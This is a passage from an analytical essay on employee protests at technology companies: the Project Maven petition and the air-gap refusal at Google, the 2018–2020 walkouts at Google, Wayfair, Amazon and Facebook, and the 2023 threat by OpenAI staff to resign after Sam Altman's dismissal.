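| Mid-May | Nearly 4,000 | About 12 | Over 90, then nearly 300 | Gizmodo; Stanford CIS; The Register |
| 1 June | Over 4,600 | At least 13 | Over 700 | Reuters; The Intercept |
| 25 June | | | 1,179 | ICRAC |

Tarnoff's introduction to the interview with Kim gives higher totals of nearly five thousand signatures and "dozens" of resignations. The signature count is plausible, since the petition was still growing, but the number of resignations is hard to reconcile with reports from the time unless it includes people who left later.

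Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) put 4,000 signatories at roughly 5 percent of Google's full-time staff, which implies a workforce of about 80,000. On that basis, the 4,600 who had signed by June were just under 6 percent, and the thirteen who resigned were about one employee in 6,000. Only a small minority of staff signed in support of the protest that made Google give up a Pentagon contract, though an unknown number of the others must have sympathised without signing.

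### The engineers who would not build the air gap

There was no mass walkout over Maven; the one at Google in November 2018 was over sexual harassment. More than 700 employees joined an internal online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, but Reuters described it as a place to vent concerns and discuss ways of protesting, and did not report that its members had stopped work. Some employees were planning a public rally in San Francisco for July when Google conceded. Kim said that strikes were a riskier tactic and would need more organisation, and that forming a union had never been considered.

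The protest came closest to a work stoppage early in 2018, when nine influential engineers in the cloud division refused to work on a security feature called an air gap. Cloud companies normally keep many customers' data on shared machines. An air gap physically separates one customer's computers from the rest of the network, so that an intelligence agency, for example, knows which machines hold its data. The engineers objected to helping the government wage war. Bloomberg's sources disagreed about the outcome. One said that Hölzle, then Google's top technical executive, had told the engineers the feature would be postponed, and another said the group had reduced the feature's scope.

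The nine engineers were only about one in 9,000 of Google's staff, so their refusal could matter only because of where they worked. A petition has no direct cost to a company because the people who sign it keep working, but a refusal to do one necessary task can hold up everything that depends on it. Google wanted to bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth about $10 billion over ten years. Parts of the contract required certificates for handling sensitive data, which Amazon and Microsoft already held. Google did not have them and might struggle to qualify without an air gap. The nine engineers could therefore obstruct a contract several hundred times larger than Google's share of Maven, and a bidding deadline made even a short delay expensive.

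A company can get around this tactic by giving the task to someone else. Bloomberg noted that the air gap was not technically very difficult and that Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. The refusal made this harder because colleagues treated the "Group of Nine" as heroes, and anyone who took over the job would have had to do openly what respected engineers had declined to do. A refusal works best when few people have the skill, or when the people who have it will not replace one another. The nine could rely on the second condition only while their colleagues stayed sympathetic. Section 7 would probably not have protected them from dismissal.

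Google dropped out of the JEDI competition that October. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, Google said that it lacked the required classification clearances and could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. Both reasons are loosely connected to the staff's campaign. Google was already behind its rivals on certification before the engineers refused any work, so their refusal may have widened an existing gap. The Bloomberg sources also described the engineers as a catalyst for the larger protest against Maven.

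### Why Google gave way

Greene announced the decision on the morning of Friday 1 June 2018, at the cloud division's weekly meeting, the Weather Report. The contract would run until it expired in March 2019, and Google would not seek another. She said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had originally decided to do so when it was chasing military work more aggressively. Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* reproduces this account, which Gizmodo got from three people. Kim was astonished. After months of campaigning, some of the protesters had begun to lose heart.

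By the standard set out earlier, the staff had vetoed a renewal, but they had not stopped the work already under way, and Google did not promise to stay out of other military AI contracts. Greene (2018) addressed the existing work bluntly in a public statement a week later, *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, writing that "Google Cloud honors its contracts". Kim had wanted the company to cancel the contract at once and admit a mistake.

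Greene's word "backlash" covers both the staff and the press, which are hard to separate. The press learned of Maven from employees, who then learned from press reports that their managers had misled them. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. On 12 April, Kim recalled, the magazine Defense One reported that Maven was a pilot for further work with the Pentagon and part of Google's effort to win JEDI. On 31 May The Intercept published internal emails in which Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. Greene announced the retreat the next morning.

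The leak may have affected the timing, but it probably did not cause the decision. Pichai had told staff the week before that ethical guidelines for military contracts were coming "very, very soon". The greater damage was to staff's trust in Greene. On 8 June she admitted in an internal email that the $9 million figure had been wrong. She wrote that she would once have corrected it earlier, but had feared that the correction would leak and start another round of bad press. The delay gave staff another reason to distrust her.

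Recruitment was also a worry, though the evidence is indirect. According to Wakabayashi and Shane, many of Google's leading AI researchers feared that Maven was a first step towards using their work in advanced weapons. Competitors wanted to hire these researchers more than anyone else, and many of the academics who signed the ICRAC letter taught the students Google hoped to hire next. Kim believed that the letter put great pressure on Li, who was also a professor at Stanford. Greene said that the company had worked closely with its leading AI researchers on the new principles. Executives therefore seem to have had reason to fear losing talent, but none of this shows that candidates were turning Google down.

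Google could also concede without losing much. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017. Fifteen million dollars over 18 months is less than 0.01 percent of that per year, and even the hoped-for $250 million a year would have been about 0.2 percent. The contract had an end date, so Google could let it lapse without breaking a commitment to a customer. Google also kept bidding for JEDI for another four months. But Black's emails described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's larger move to the cloud, so in giving up a small contract Google was also risking a possible route to much bigger ones.

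Staff pressure still looks like the main cause. Without the employees, the press would have had no story to report, and there would have been no sign that researchers might leave. Wakabayashi and Shane wrote that Google hoped to head off a rebellion, which fits what Greene told the meeting. But Google had little to lose by reversing its decision, cared a good deal about its image, and had a natural date for the reversal. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a petition could do against a contract that mattered more to the employer.

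### Who took over the work

The Pentagon had plenty of alternatives to Google. Amazon had been a contender for the original contract and already ran some Maven-related work on its servers. A month after news of Google's involvement broke, the Pentagon put another $100 million into the programme.

In March 2019, as Google's contract was ending, its senior vice president Kent Walker told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company would take over. Walker did not name the company, but wrote that it would use ordinary Google Cloud computing, rather than Google's AI services, for "some workloads". Part of the project might therefore keep running on Google's computers after Google's engineers had left it. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

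Palantir, a data-analysis company, now supplies Project Maven's main product, the Maven Smart System. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the company won a five-year contract in May 2024 to extend the system to thousands of users at five US combatant commands. In March 2026, *Maven Smart System στο οπλοστάσιο των ΗΠΑ* (iGuRu.gr, 2026), citing a memo seen by Reuters, reported that the Pentagon intended to make the system a programme of record, which brings long-term funding.

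More than 100,000 personnel were using the Maven Smart System by September 2026, a Pentagon official told a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The following month, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as a battlefield management system, which is much more than a tool for labelling objects in video.

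The protest constrained Google but not the Pentagon, so whether it failed depends on what the staff wanted. Those who wanted no part in military targeting got most of what they asked for, at least for some years, but those who hoped to keep AI out of drone warfare did not. Kim had often heard the objection that someone else would build it, and answered that a refusal at one company encourages workers elsewhere to refuse as well. Employees at Amazon and Microsoft did write protest letters in 2018, over facial recognition and JEDI. But the Pentagon needed only one willing and capable supplier, which it found, so the work continued.

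### The AI principles and their revision

The staff's other demand was for a policy, and on 7 June 2018 Pichai published a set of AI principles. City AM's *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles* lists the four kinds of application that Google said it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly help injure them, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

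This was narrower than a promise never to build warfare technology. Greene wrote on the same day that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, productivity tools and healthcare. The principles might not even have ruled out Maven, since Google had insisted all along that the project was not meant to injure anyone. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, thought it unclear whether the principles could stop the company from taking on similar programmes. The principles did have some effect if Google's explanation for leaving the JEDI competition was sincere.

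The list lasted six years and eight months, until Google removed it from its website on 4 February 2025. It was still there on 30 January, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should be ahead in the global competition for AI leadership. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

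Instead of applying the four exclusions, Google would assess whether the benefits of each piece of work substantially outweighed its potential risks. It would also consider whether a customer needed custom research or only widely available technology. Walker had drawn much the same distinction in 2019, when he separated basic computing from AI services. This kind of test gives managers more discretion than a list of exclusions, and it gives employees less to cite when they object. Protesters could previously argue that a contract broke a published promise, but now they have to argue that managers weighed the benefits and risks badly.

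The staff could not hold Google to the original list, because it was a company policy that Google could rewrite without asking anyone. Unlike Goodyear's tire builders, who could answer a broken promise with another sit-down, Google's employees would have needed to rebuild a campaign. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, over the objections of hundreds of staff. The agreement came amid a wider argument about whether employees should overrule elected governments.

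### Less room to organise

By then a campaign like the one in 2018 would have been harder to start. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that Google had learned from the episode and "very much started to crack down on internal communication". She said it shut down many internal mailing lists and the internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

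The Maven campaign had used these tools. The objectors first reached the wider staff through a post on the social network and kept signatories informed through an announcement list. An employee who worried about a contract in 2018 could find out within a day that a thousand colleagues felt the same. Without such channels, a manager may hear little dissent and wrongly conclude that little exists.

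Laura Nolan is only one former employee, with a strong view of the company, and Google may have had other reasons for retiring old systems. She also blamed layoffs and cost-cutting, which have left technology workers with less bargaining power than they had in 2018. But a researcher still at Google DeepMind described a similar problem in May 2026. The researcher said many colleagues did not know that the company had signed the classified contract, and some had not heard of the letter against it, because there was no internal communication about either.

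## Walkouts at technology companies from 2018 to 2020

Five months after Google agreed to let the Maven contract lapse, thousands of its staff walked out over sexual harassment. Over the next two years, employees of Amazon, Facebook and the furniture retailer Wayfair also stopped work for a day or less. None of these groups held a union vote, and all four employers knew about the protests beforehand. Google's staff mainly wanted the company to treat its workers differently, whereas the other three groups objected to business decisions: a sale at Wayfair, a climate policy at Amazon and a choice about what a politician could post on Facebook.

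### The Google walkout of 1 November 2018

On 25 October 2018 the New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, $90 million when he left, although it had found a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. Rubin disputed the report. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, which Google owns, thought the executives' response at a staff meeting was "flimsy". The day after the report, she set up an internal group for angry colleagues and shared it with a mailing list for new and expectant mothers. CNN's *One year after the Google walkout, key organizers reflect on the risk* (2019) reports that seven to nine people took charge of planning over the weekend and drafted demands, while others organised their own offices. An online form collected hundreds of anonymous stories, some about what happened after people reported harassment.

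By early Tuesday, more than 200 people planned to join the Google walkout (Dobush, 2018, *Google Workers Are Planning a Walkout this Week. Here's What They're Protesting*). On Thursday, the organisers counted more than 20,000 participants (Segarra, 2018, *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy*). The walkout grew quickly in large part because staff were already angry about Maven and about Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher and one of the walkout's organisers, had campaigned against both.

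The walkout began in Tokyo, where 100 people left the office at 11:10 a.m., and moved west through the time zones to reach 50 cities. Axios (2018) reported nearly 3,000 participants in New York and nearly 4,000 at the headquarters in Mountain View, California, which together would be about a third of the organisers' total of 20,000. That total included contractors, who outnumbered Google's employees. Google and its parent company had a little over 100,000 employees the following spring, so the participants were probably less than a tenth of everyone who worked for Google.

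Google knew about the walkout several days in advance and welcomed it. It told staff earlier that week that those who wished to take part would have the support they needed, according to a statement in WBUR's *Cambridge Google Employees Walkout, Demand Better Policies For Women* (2018). Sundar Pichai sent a supportive memo, and the chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, walked out with her team. Kowitt (2019), in *Inside Google's Civil War*, reported that some organisers resented this as an attempt to turn the walkout into a sort of approved company picnic, and that some asked why Porat did not use her position to grant the demands.

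### What the Google staff won

The organisers made five demands. Portside's *We're the Organizers of the Google Walkout. Here Are Our Demands* gives most of them in the organisers' own words. Pichai replied a week after the walkout. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019) compared the demands with Google's responses. The table below splits two of the demands because Google treated their parts differently.

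| Demand | Google's response within a year |
|---|---|
| End forced arbitration for everyone, including contractors | Ended it for Google's own employees, in two stages |
| Let workers bring a colleague to meetings with human resources | Agreed, but each employee could accompany others only twice a year |
| End unequal pay and opportunity, and give staff data on pay gaps | Repeated its diversity goals and promised diverse shortlists for most senior jobs, but did not respond on pay data |
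| Publish a report on sexual harassment, including exit packages for accused executives | Promised an internal report on substantiated complaints and disciplinary action |
| Create a safe, anonymous way to report misconduct, open to contractors | Promised to revamp the process and set up a specialist team, but left contractors' complaints to the firms that employed them |
| Have the chief diversity officer report directly to the chief executive | No change |
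| Put an employee representative on the board | No response |

The clearest gain was a limit on forced arbitration, which requires employees to give up the right to sue their employer and take disputes to a private arbitrator. In Pichai's *A note to our employees*, Google made arbitration optional only for individual claims of sexual harassment or assault, so employees still could not sue over racial discrimination.

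A group led by two employees, Tanuja Gupta and Vicki Tardif, kept campaigning against mandatory arbitration. They ran phone banks and arranged to lobby Congress for a national ban. In February 2019, about a week before a planned trip to Washington, Google dropped mandatory arbitration for all employee disputes. ABA Journal's *Google ends mandatory arbitration of workplace disputes* reported that the change would take effect on 21 March and that Google would also stop making employees give up class actions. The labour-law professor Charlotte Garden told BenefitsPRO (2019) that allowing class actions made it practical to sue over unpaid wages, where a single claim might be too small to cover the cost of a case.

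The timing suggests that the walkout won the narrow concession and that the later campaign helped win the broader one, though Google may already have been moving in that direction. The new policy did not cover contractors or several other Alphabet companies, such as the self-driving car developer Waymo.

Google was more willing to improve its own procedures than to let anyone else check them. It kept the harassment figures internal, withheld the pay data and ignored the request for a board seat. Google's *Our commitments and actions* (2018) said that the diversity officer already made recommendations to the board through one of its committees. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer and longtime activist at Google, was most disappointed about the board seat and resigned a few months after the walkout. A seat would have given staff a regular say in later decisions without another protest.

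### What happened to the organisers

In an internal letter in April 2019, Stapleton and Whittaker accused Google of retaliating against them. Ten other employees signed the letter (Kowitt, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*, 2019). Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout she learned she would be demoted and lose half the people who reported to her. She wrote that after she complained, her manager ignored her and she was told to take medical leave, although she was not ill. Google reversed the demotion after she hired a lawyer.

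Whittaker's complaint was more directly about AI. Earlier that month Google had disbanded a new AI ethics council after staff objected to one of its members, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Whittaker wrote that she was then told that to stay at Google she would have to give up her work on AI ethics, including at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation she had co-founded.

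Google said that it had investigated both cases and found no retaliation, and that it often reorganised teams for business reasons. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, so neither settles whether Google retaliated. Whittaker's treatment is also hard to attribute to the walkout in particular, because she had opposed several of the company's projects.

About 10,000 Google employees watched a staff-run meeting on retaliation, live or recorded, according to an internal post quoted by Fortune (2019). On 1 May, employees held a sit-in. Stapleton and Whittaker both left that summer, and by the walkout's first anniversary at least four of the core organisers had gone. Google had also asked the federal labour board to undo a rule that let employees organise over their work email, a change that would have made a second campaign harder to start. Stapleton and Whittaker still called the walkout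 a success.

### Wayfair, June 2019

Wayfair's staff objected to an order from a contractor called BCFS, which was buying about $200,000 worth of bedroom furniture for a detention centre in Carrizo Springs, Texas, that would hold up to 3,000 migrant teenagers. On 21 June 2019, about 550 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop doing business with such contractors, according to Cohan (2019), in *3 Reasons To Sell Wayfair On Today's Employee Walkout*. They also wanted a code of ethics for sales to organisations, and for the profit from this order to go to RAICES, a charity that gives immigrants legal help.

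Wayfair executives held a meeting to hear the complaints but refused to cancel the order. They said the company would "sell to any customer who is acting within the laws" of the countries where it operated, and that not all employees or customers agreed on such issues. Staff announced a walkout a day in advance. WBUR's *Wayfair Employees Stage Walkout To Protest Sales Of Furniture To Border Facility* (2019) reports that on 26 June about 50 people left the Boston office and joined a few hundred others in a nearby square.

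That morning Wayfair told staff that it would give $100,000 to the Red Cross, but it went ahead with the sale. The donation was more than its employees had asked for, since the expected profit on the order was about $86,000, as Olson and LeBlanc reported in *Wayfair workers protest furniture sale to detention center* (2019). The company evidently cared more about keeping the right to choose its customers than about the money.

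### Amazon, September 2019

Of the four companies, Amazon had the longest notice of its walkout. On 9 September, a group called Amazon Employees for Climate Justice announced a walkout for 20 September, the day of a worldwide climate protest. More than 8,100 employees, about 1 percent of the workforce, had already signed an open letter from the group. The group wanted Amazon to reach zero emissions by 2030, stop designing cloud services for oil and gas extraction, and stop funding politicians who delayed climate legislation.

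The day before the walkout, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, promised the company would reach net-zero emissions by 2040 and run entirely on renewable energy by 2030. He also announced an order for 100,000 electric delivery vans. The Los Angeles Times' *Jeff Bezos expanded Amazon's climate change pledge. His workers want more* (2019) reported that employees had sought the renewable-energy target. But Bezos said Amazon would keep selling to the oil and gas industry and would only take a "hard look" at its political donations.

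Amazon employees called the company's climate pledge a huge win but still walked out. As many as 2,000 took part, according to Scientific American's *Amazon Workers Win Climate Dispute, But It Is "Not Enough"*. Organisers gave a higher estimate of more than 3,000 tech workers in Seattle alone, where staff from other companies had joined the Amazon employees (CNN, 2019).

Amazon conceded before anyone left work, so any credit belongs to the months of campaigning and the announced walkout date, not the walkout itself. Other factors also influenced Bezos. A United Nations climate summit was due to open the following Monday, and Amazon had already invested $440 million in Rivian, the maker of the vans. The campaign probably brought the pledge forward or made it more ambitious, but it is hard to say by how much.

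Amazon required employees to get approval before speaking publicly about its business. In January 2020, 357 employees together defied this rule by publishing criticism of the company (Fortune, 2020).

### Facebook, June 2020

The Facebook walkout most resembles a dispute over an AI deployment decision of the four, because staff objected to a use of the product that the company permitted. On 28 May 2020, during protests over the death of George Floyd in police custody, President Trump posted that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter put a warning on the same message. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, left it up without a warning because he judged that it did not break the company's rule against inciting violence.

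Employees criticised Zuckerberg publicly over the weekend, and on Monday 1 June hundreds refused to work, according to The New York Times' *Facebook Employees Stage Virtual Walkout to Protest Trump Posts* (2020). One employee put the number in the thousands. Most were working from home because of the pandemic, so many marked their absence with automatic email replies. All seven engineers who maintained React, a code library that supports Facebook's apps, took part. Facebook let people take the day off without using their holiday allowance, as Potkin, Culliford and Paul reported in *Facebook staffers walk out saying Trump's posts should be reined in* (2020).

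The next day Zuckerberg told staff at a 90-minute meeting that he would not change his mind about the post. Wagner and Frier (2020), in *Facebook's Zuckerberg defends his handling of Trump post to staff*, reported two smaller concessions: an information hub for voters and a senior executive to sponsor work on racial justice. Zuckerberg also said that Facebook was considering ways to flag posts without removing them. On 5 June he promised to review the policies on state use of force and voter suppression, according to CNN's *Zuckerberg posts 'Black lives matter' and pledges to review Facebook's policies* (2020).

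On 26 June Facebook announced that it would label posts that broke its rules but were newsworthy enough to keep. Advertisers were boycotting the company by then, and MPR News' *In reversal, Facebook to label politicians' rule-breaking posts as ad boycott grows* (2020) linked the announcement to the boycott. Staff probably helped put labels on the agenda, since Zuckerberg had raised the idea with them more than three weeks earlier, but advertisers may well have determined when he acted. The new policy gave Facebook no reason to label the post that started the dispute, because the company still held that the post broke no rule.

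### Working conditions and business decisions

In these four cases, employers conceded more on working conditions than on what they sold or permitted. Google changed its arbitration policy and complaints procedure. Wayfair kept its customer, Amazon kept its oil and gas customers, and Facebook left the post up. Amazon's climate pledge falls between the two categories, since it changed how the company powered its buildings and delivered parcels.

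Money explains part of the difference. Ending forced arbitration exposed Google to more lawsuits but did not require it to turn away revenue. Amazon's cloud division, which served the oil companies, brought in 12 percent of the company's sales but 59 percent of its operating income in 2018. Money can't explain Wayfair's refusal, because the sale was tiny. An employer that drops one lawful customer at its staff's request can expect requests to drop others. Pichai made a similar point after the Maven protest, when he said that Google was not run "by referendum".

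Still, Google changed several business decisions in this period without a walkout over any of them. It let Maven lapse, abandoned Dragonfly and disbanded the AI ethics council, each after staff objected. As with Maven, Google had little to lose by giving up the other two, since Dragonfly had not launched and the council brought in no revenue. Staff seem able to affect business decisions when the company has little to lose by changing course, and walkouts seem to have little effect when it has more at stake. Four well-known cases are too few to establish this firmly.

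### What a short walkout costs

An obvious objection is that a software company loses little when its staff leave for an afternoon. At Goodyear, tyre production stopped when the tyre builders sat down, but Google kept selling search advertisements while 20,000 people stood outside. The median Google employee earned almost $200,000 a year, or about $800 per working day. Even if everyone who walked out had earned that much and stayed away all day, Google would have lost about $16 million worth of work, compared with Alphabet's revenue of about $300 million a day in 2017.

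The year after the Google walkout supports the objection. The Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019) found that Alphabet had set new records for quarterly revenue and profit since the walkout. The company reported in April 2019 that its workforce had grown by more than 20 percent in a year, so the bad publicity had not stopped people from joining. Google and Facebook also supported the protesters, which suggests that neither company was worried about losing the hours of work.

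Defenders of walkouts reply that the pressure comes mainly from publicity, which can bring in people with more power over the company, rather than from lost hours. Wayfair's share price fell more than 5 percent on the day news of its walkout spread, and some customers called for a boycott. But the shares rose about 1 percent the next day, and Wayfair did not give way. Facebook's advertisers had far more effect. When the owner of Dove and Ben & Jerry's said it would stop advertising on Facebook for the rest of the year, Facebook's shares fell more than 8 percent, or about $50 billion in market value, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook to label all rule-breaking posts* (2020).

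Workers also learn from a walkout how many of their colleagues agree with them. On the Tuesday before Google's protest, about 200 people planned to join, but about 20,000 took part. Organisers said the protest showed them how much influence they could have together. In May 2019 about 200 employees of the video game developer Riot Games walked out over forced arbitration, and one of their organisers said that watching the Google protest had helped them choose that tactic.

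Turnout can also work against the organisers. Wayfair's managers received a letter with about 550 names, then saw a much smaller group leave the office. Other employees may already have been in the square, but an employer can conclude from a low turnout that many of the people who signed will not go further. A high turnout doesn't keep a campaign going by itself either. Google's organisers disagreed about what to do next and split into groups working on separate issues, one of which campaigned for the broader change on arbitration.

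Some Google employees looked for ways to keep pressure on the company after they returned to work. A few had refused to interview job candidates during the Maven dispute, and more did so after the retaliation claims. These "interview strikes" made it harder for Google to hire while letting the employees keep their jobs.

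## The 2023 threat by OpenAI staff to resign

Employers lost a few hours of work in the walkouts of 2018 to 2020. In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to resign, and within two days they had most of what they wanted. They were supporting their chief executive, Sam Altman, against the board that had dismissed him, whereas the protesters at Google, Wayfair, Amazon and Facebook had been trying to restrain their executives.

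OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. The independent directors held no shares, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's dismissal, so they would not profit from a higher valuation. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

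### Five days in November

Four directors dismissed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and three independent directors. These were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. On the evening of Thursday 16 November they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit, Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday.

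The board published its statement at once. The only reason it gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for directors to do their job, and it offered no examples. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. They expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours. The Information reported that three senior researchers followed him that night: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Szymon Sidor; and Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated risks from AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that a "whole horde" of others had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too.

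By Saturday evening the staff had two possible places to go. Brockman later told Farnam Street how a backup company, "Phoenix", took shape at Altman's house that morning. Microsoft's lawyers prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), OpenAI's directors also met Anthropic, a rival developer, to discuss a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but the proposal did not go ahead.

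Altman and Brockman spent the weekend negotiating to return. Late on Sunday the board turned them down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced just before midnight that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory.

The letter became public on Monday morning. The signatories demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman, and that every director resign after the board had appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". Otherwise they would move "imminently" to Microsoft, which they wrote had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. The counts below come from Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face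 of staff revolt*. Some early reports put the workforce at 700, but the percentages here use the later figure of about 770.

| Monday 20 November | Signatures | Share of about 770 staff | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 505 | 66% | Engadget |
| Afternoon | Over 700 | Over 90% | Engadget |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

Sutskever was among the first 505 to sign. Staff had put growing pressure on him over the weekend, and on Monday he wrote publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Murati had also signed. The other three directors still formed a majority, and that night they held out. According to The Irish Times, they were prepared to test whether employees would really quit.

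On Tuesday the two sides negotiated the membership of a new board. Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about candidates, and Scott gave one of them a "strong strong no". The two sides agreed on Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. By Wednesday 22 November, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were no longer on the board. Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Altman had agreed to an internal investigation of his conduct. The staff got their chief executive back, but they had also demanded that every director leave, and D'Angelo stayed.

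### Why the threat was hard to dismiss

Employees who threaten to quit usually have to find new jobs one by one and may end up scattered, but Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff, who would keep the same managers and colleagues. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of matching their pay and the shares they had not yet fully earned at roughly $25 billion. That was about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, and nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Nadella said that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to go to Microsoft's competitors, which gave him a strong reason to keep the offer open. Competitors were trying to recruit them, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who sent him a CV.

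The number of signatures mattered because OpenAI could not have replaced that many people. Google could easily absorb thirteen resignations over Maven, but a developer that loses 97 percent of its staff has almost nobody left to run its models or fulfill its contracts. By Monday, some customers were already approaching two competitors, Anthropic and Cohere.

The signatures of senior people weakened the board's position further. The board had chosen Murati to run the company on Friday, and by Monday she was threatening to leave it. Once Altman and Brockman were gone, Sutskever was the only director who worked at OpenAI full time, and he had the standing among researchers to defend the decision to them. After he signed, the remaining directors had no well-known figure inside the company to speak for them.

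Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close at the beginning of December, and the investors had not yet sent any money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that it could lure Altman back, but that his absence could jeopardize the sale.

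A payout due in two weeks normally keeps people in their jobs, since anyone who resigns beforehand loses it. But this payout depended on Altman, so employees who stayed loyal to the board would probably have lost it too. Those who left for Microsoft would have lost it as well, with only Microsoft's word that it would make up the loss. Employees' money was fairly safe only if Altman returned. That explains very well why people signed, but it doesn't show that they would have left.

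Some of the employees apparently doubted the threat themselves. Wccftech, relaying interviews by Business Insider, reported that Microsoft's offer was only verbal, that one employee thought it unlikely to cover lost equity, and that another said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. DailyAI stated the conclusion in its headline, *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. The court records make the threat look more serious than these employees thought, because Microsoft had set up the subsidiary and estimated the cost. But the estimate didn't bind Microsoft to hire anyone, and some of the 747 would surely have stayed at OpenAI or gone elsewhere.

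The directors had reason to take the threat seriously even if they doubted that all 747 employees who made it would leave. If a third of the staff had left, including the leading researchers, OpenAI might not have recovered. The directors could not test the threat without risking the organisation.

The threat to resign was probably decisive. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the dispute. The order of events supports this, since the board refused to reinstate Altman on Sunday, before the letter, and agreed on Tuesday, after it. But Microsoft and the investors were also pressing for his return. Some investors were considering legal action against the board, and the staff's threat would have been much weaker without Nadella's offer.

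### A ballot without secrecy

Within about a day, 97 percent of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter threatening to resign. The United Auto Workers' strike vote of August 2023 averaged the same percentage in favor. OpenAI's figure was more impressive in one respect, because it was a share of the whole workforce, while a union reports a share of the votes cast.

In other respects the letter was much weaker evidence of what staff thought. The company was small enough for people to notice who had signed and who had not. No outside body checked the names, and journalists relied on people close to the events for the totals. There was also no period for debate. The board had barely explained the dismissal, and staff had to judge it over a weekend in which the company had three chief executives.

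Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, later described the same pressure, although he agreed that the directors should resign. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that outsiders didn't appreciate how frightened people were of opposing Altman, whom she accused of a history of retaliation. Toner is not a neutral witness, since she had lost her board seat because of the letter. But employees didn't need to think badly of Altman to see a risk in not signing. As more people signed, Altman became more likely to return, and those who had declined to ask for him back became more likely to end up working for him. The last two hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of opinion at OpenAI than the first five hundred.

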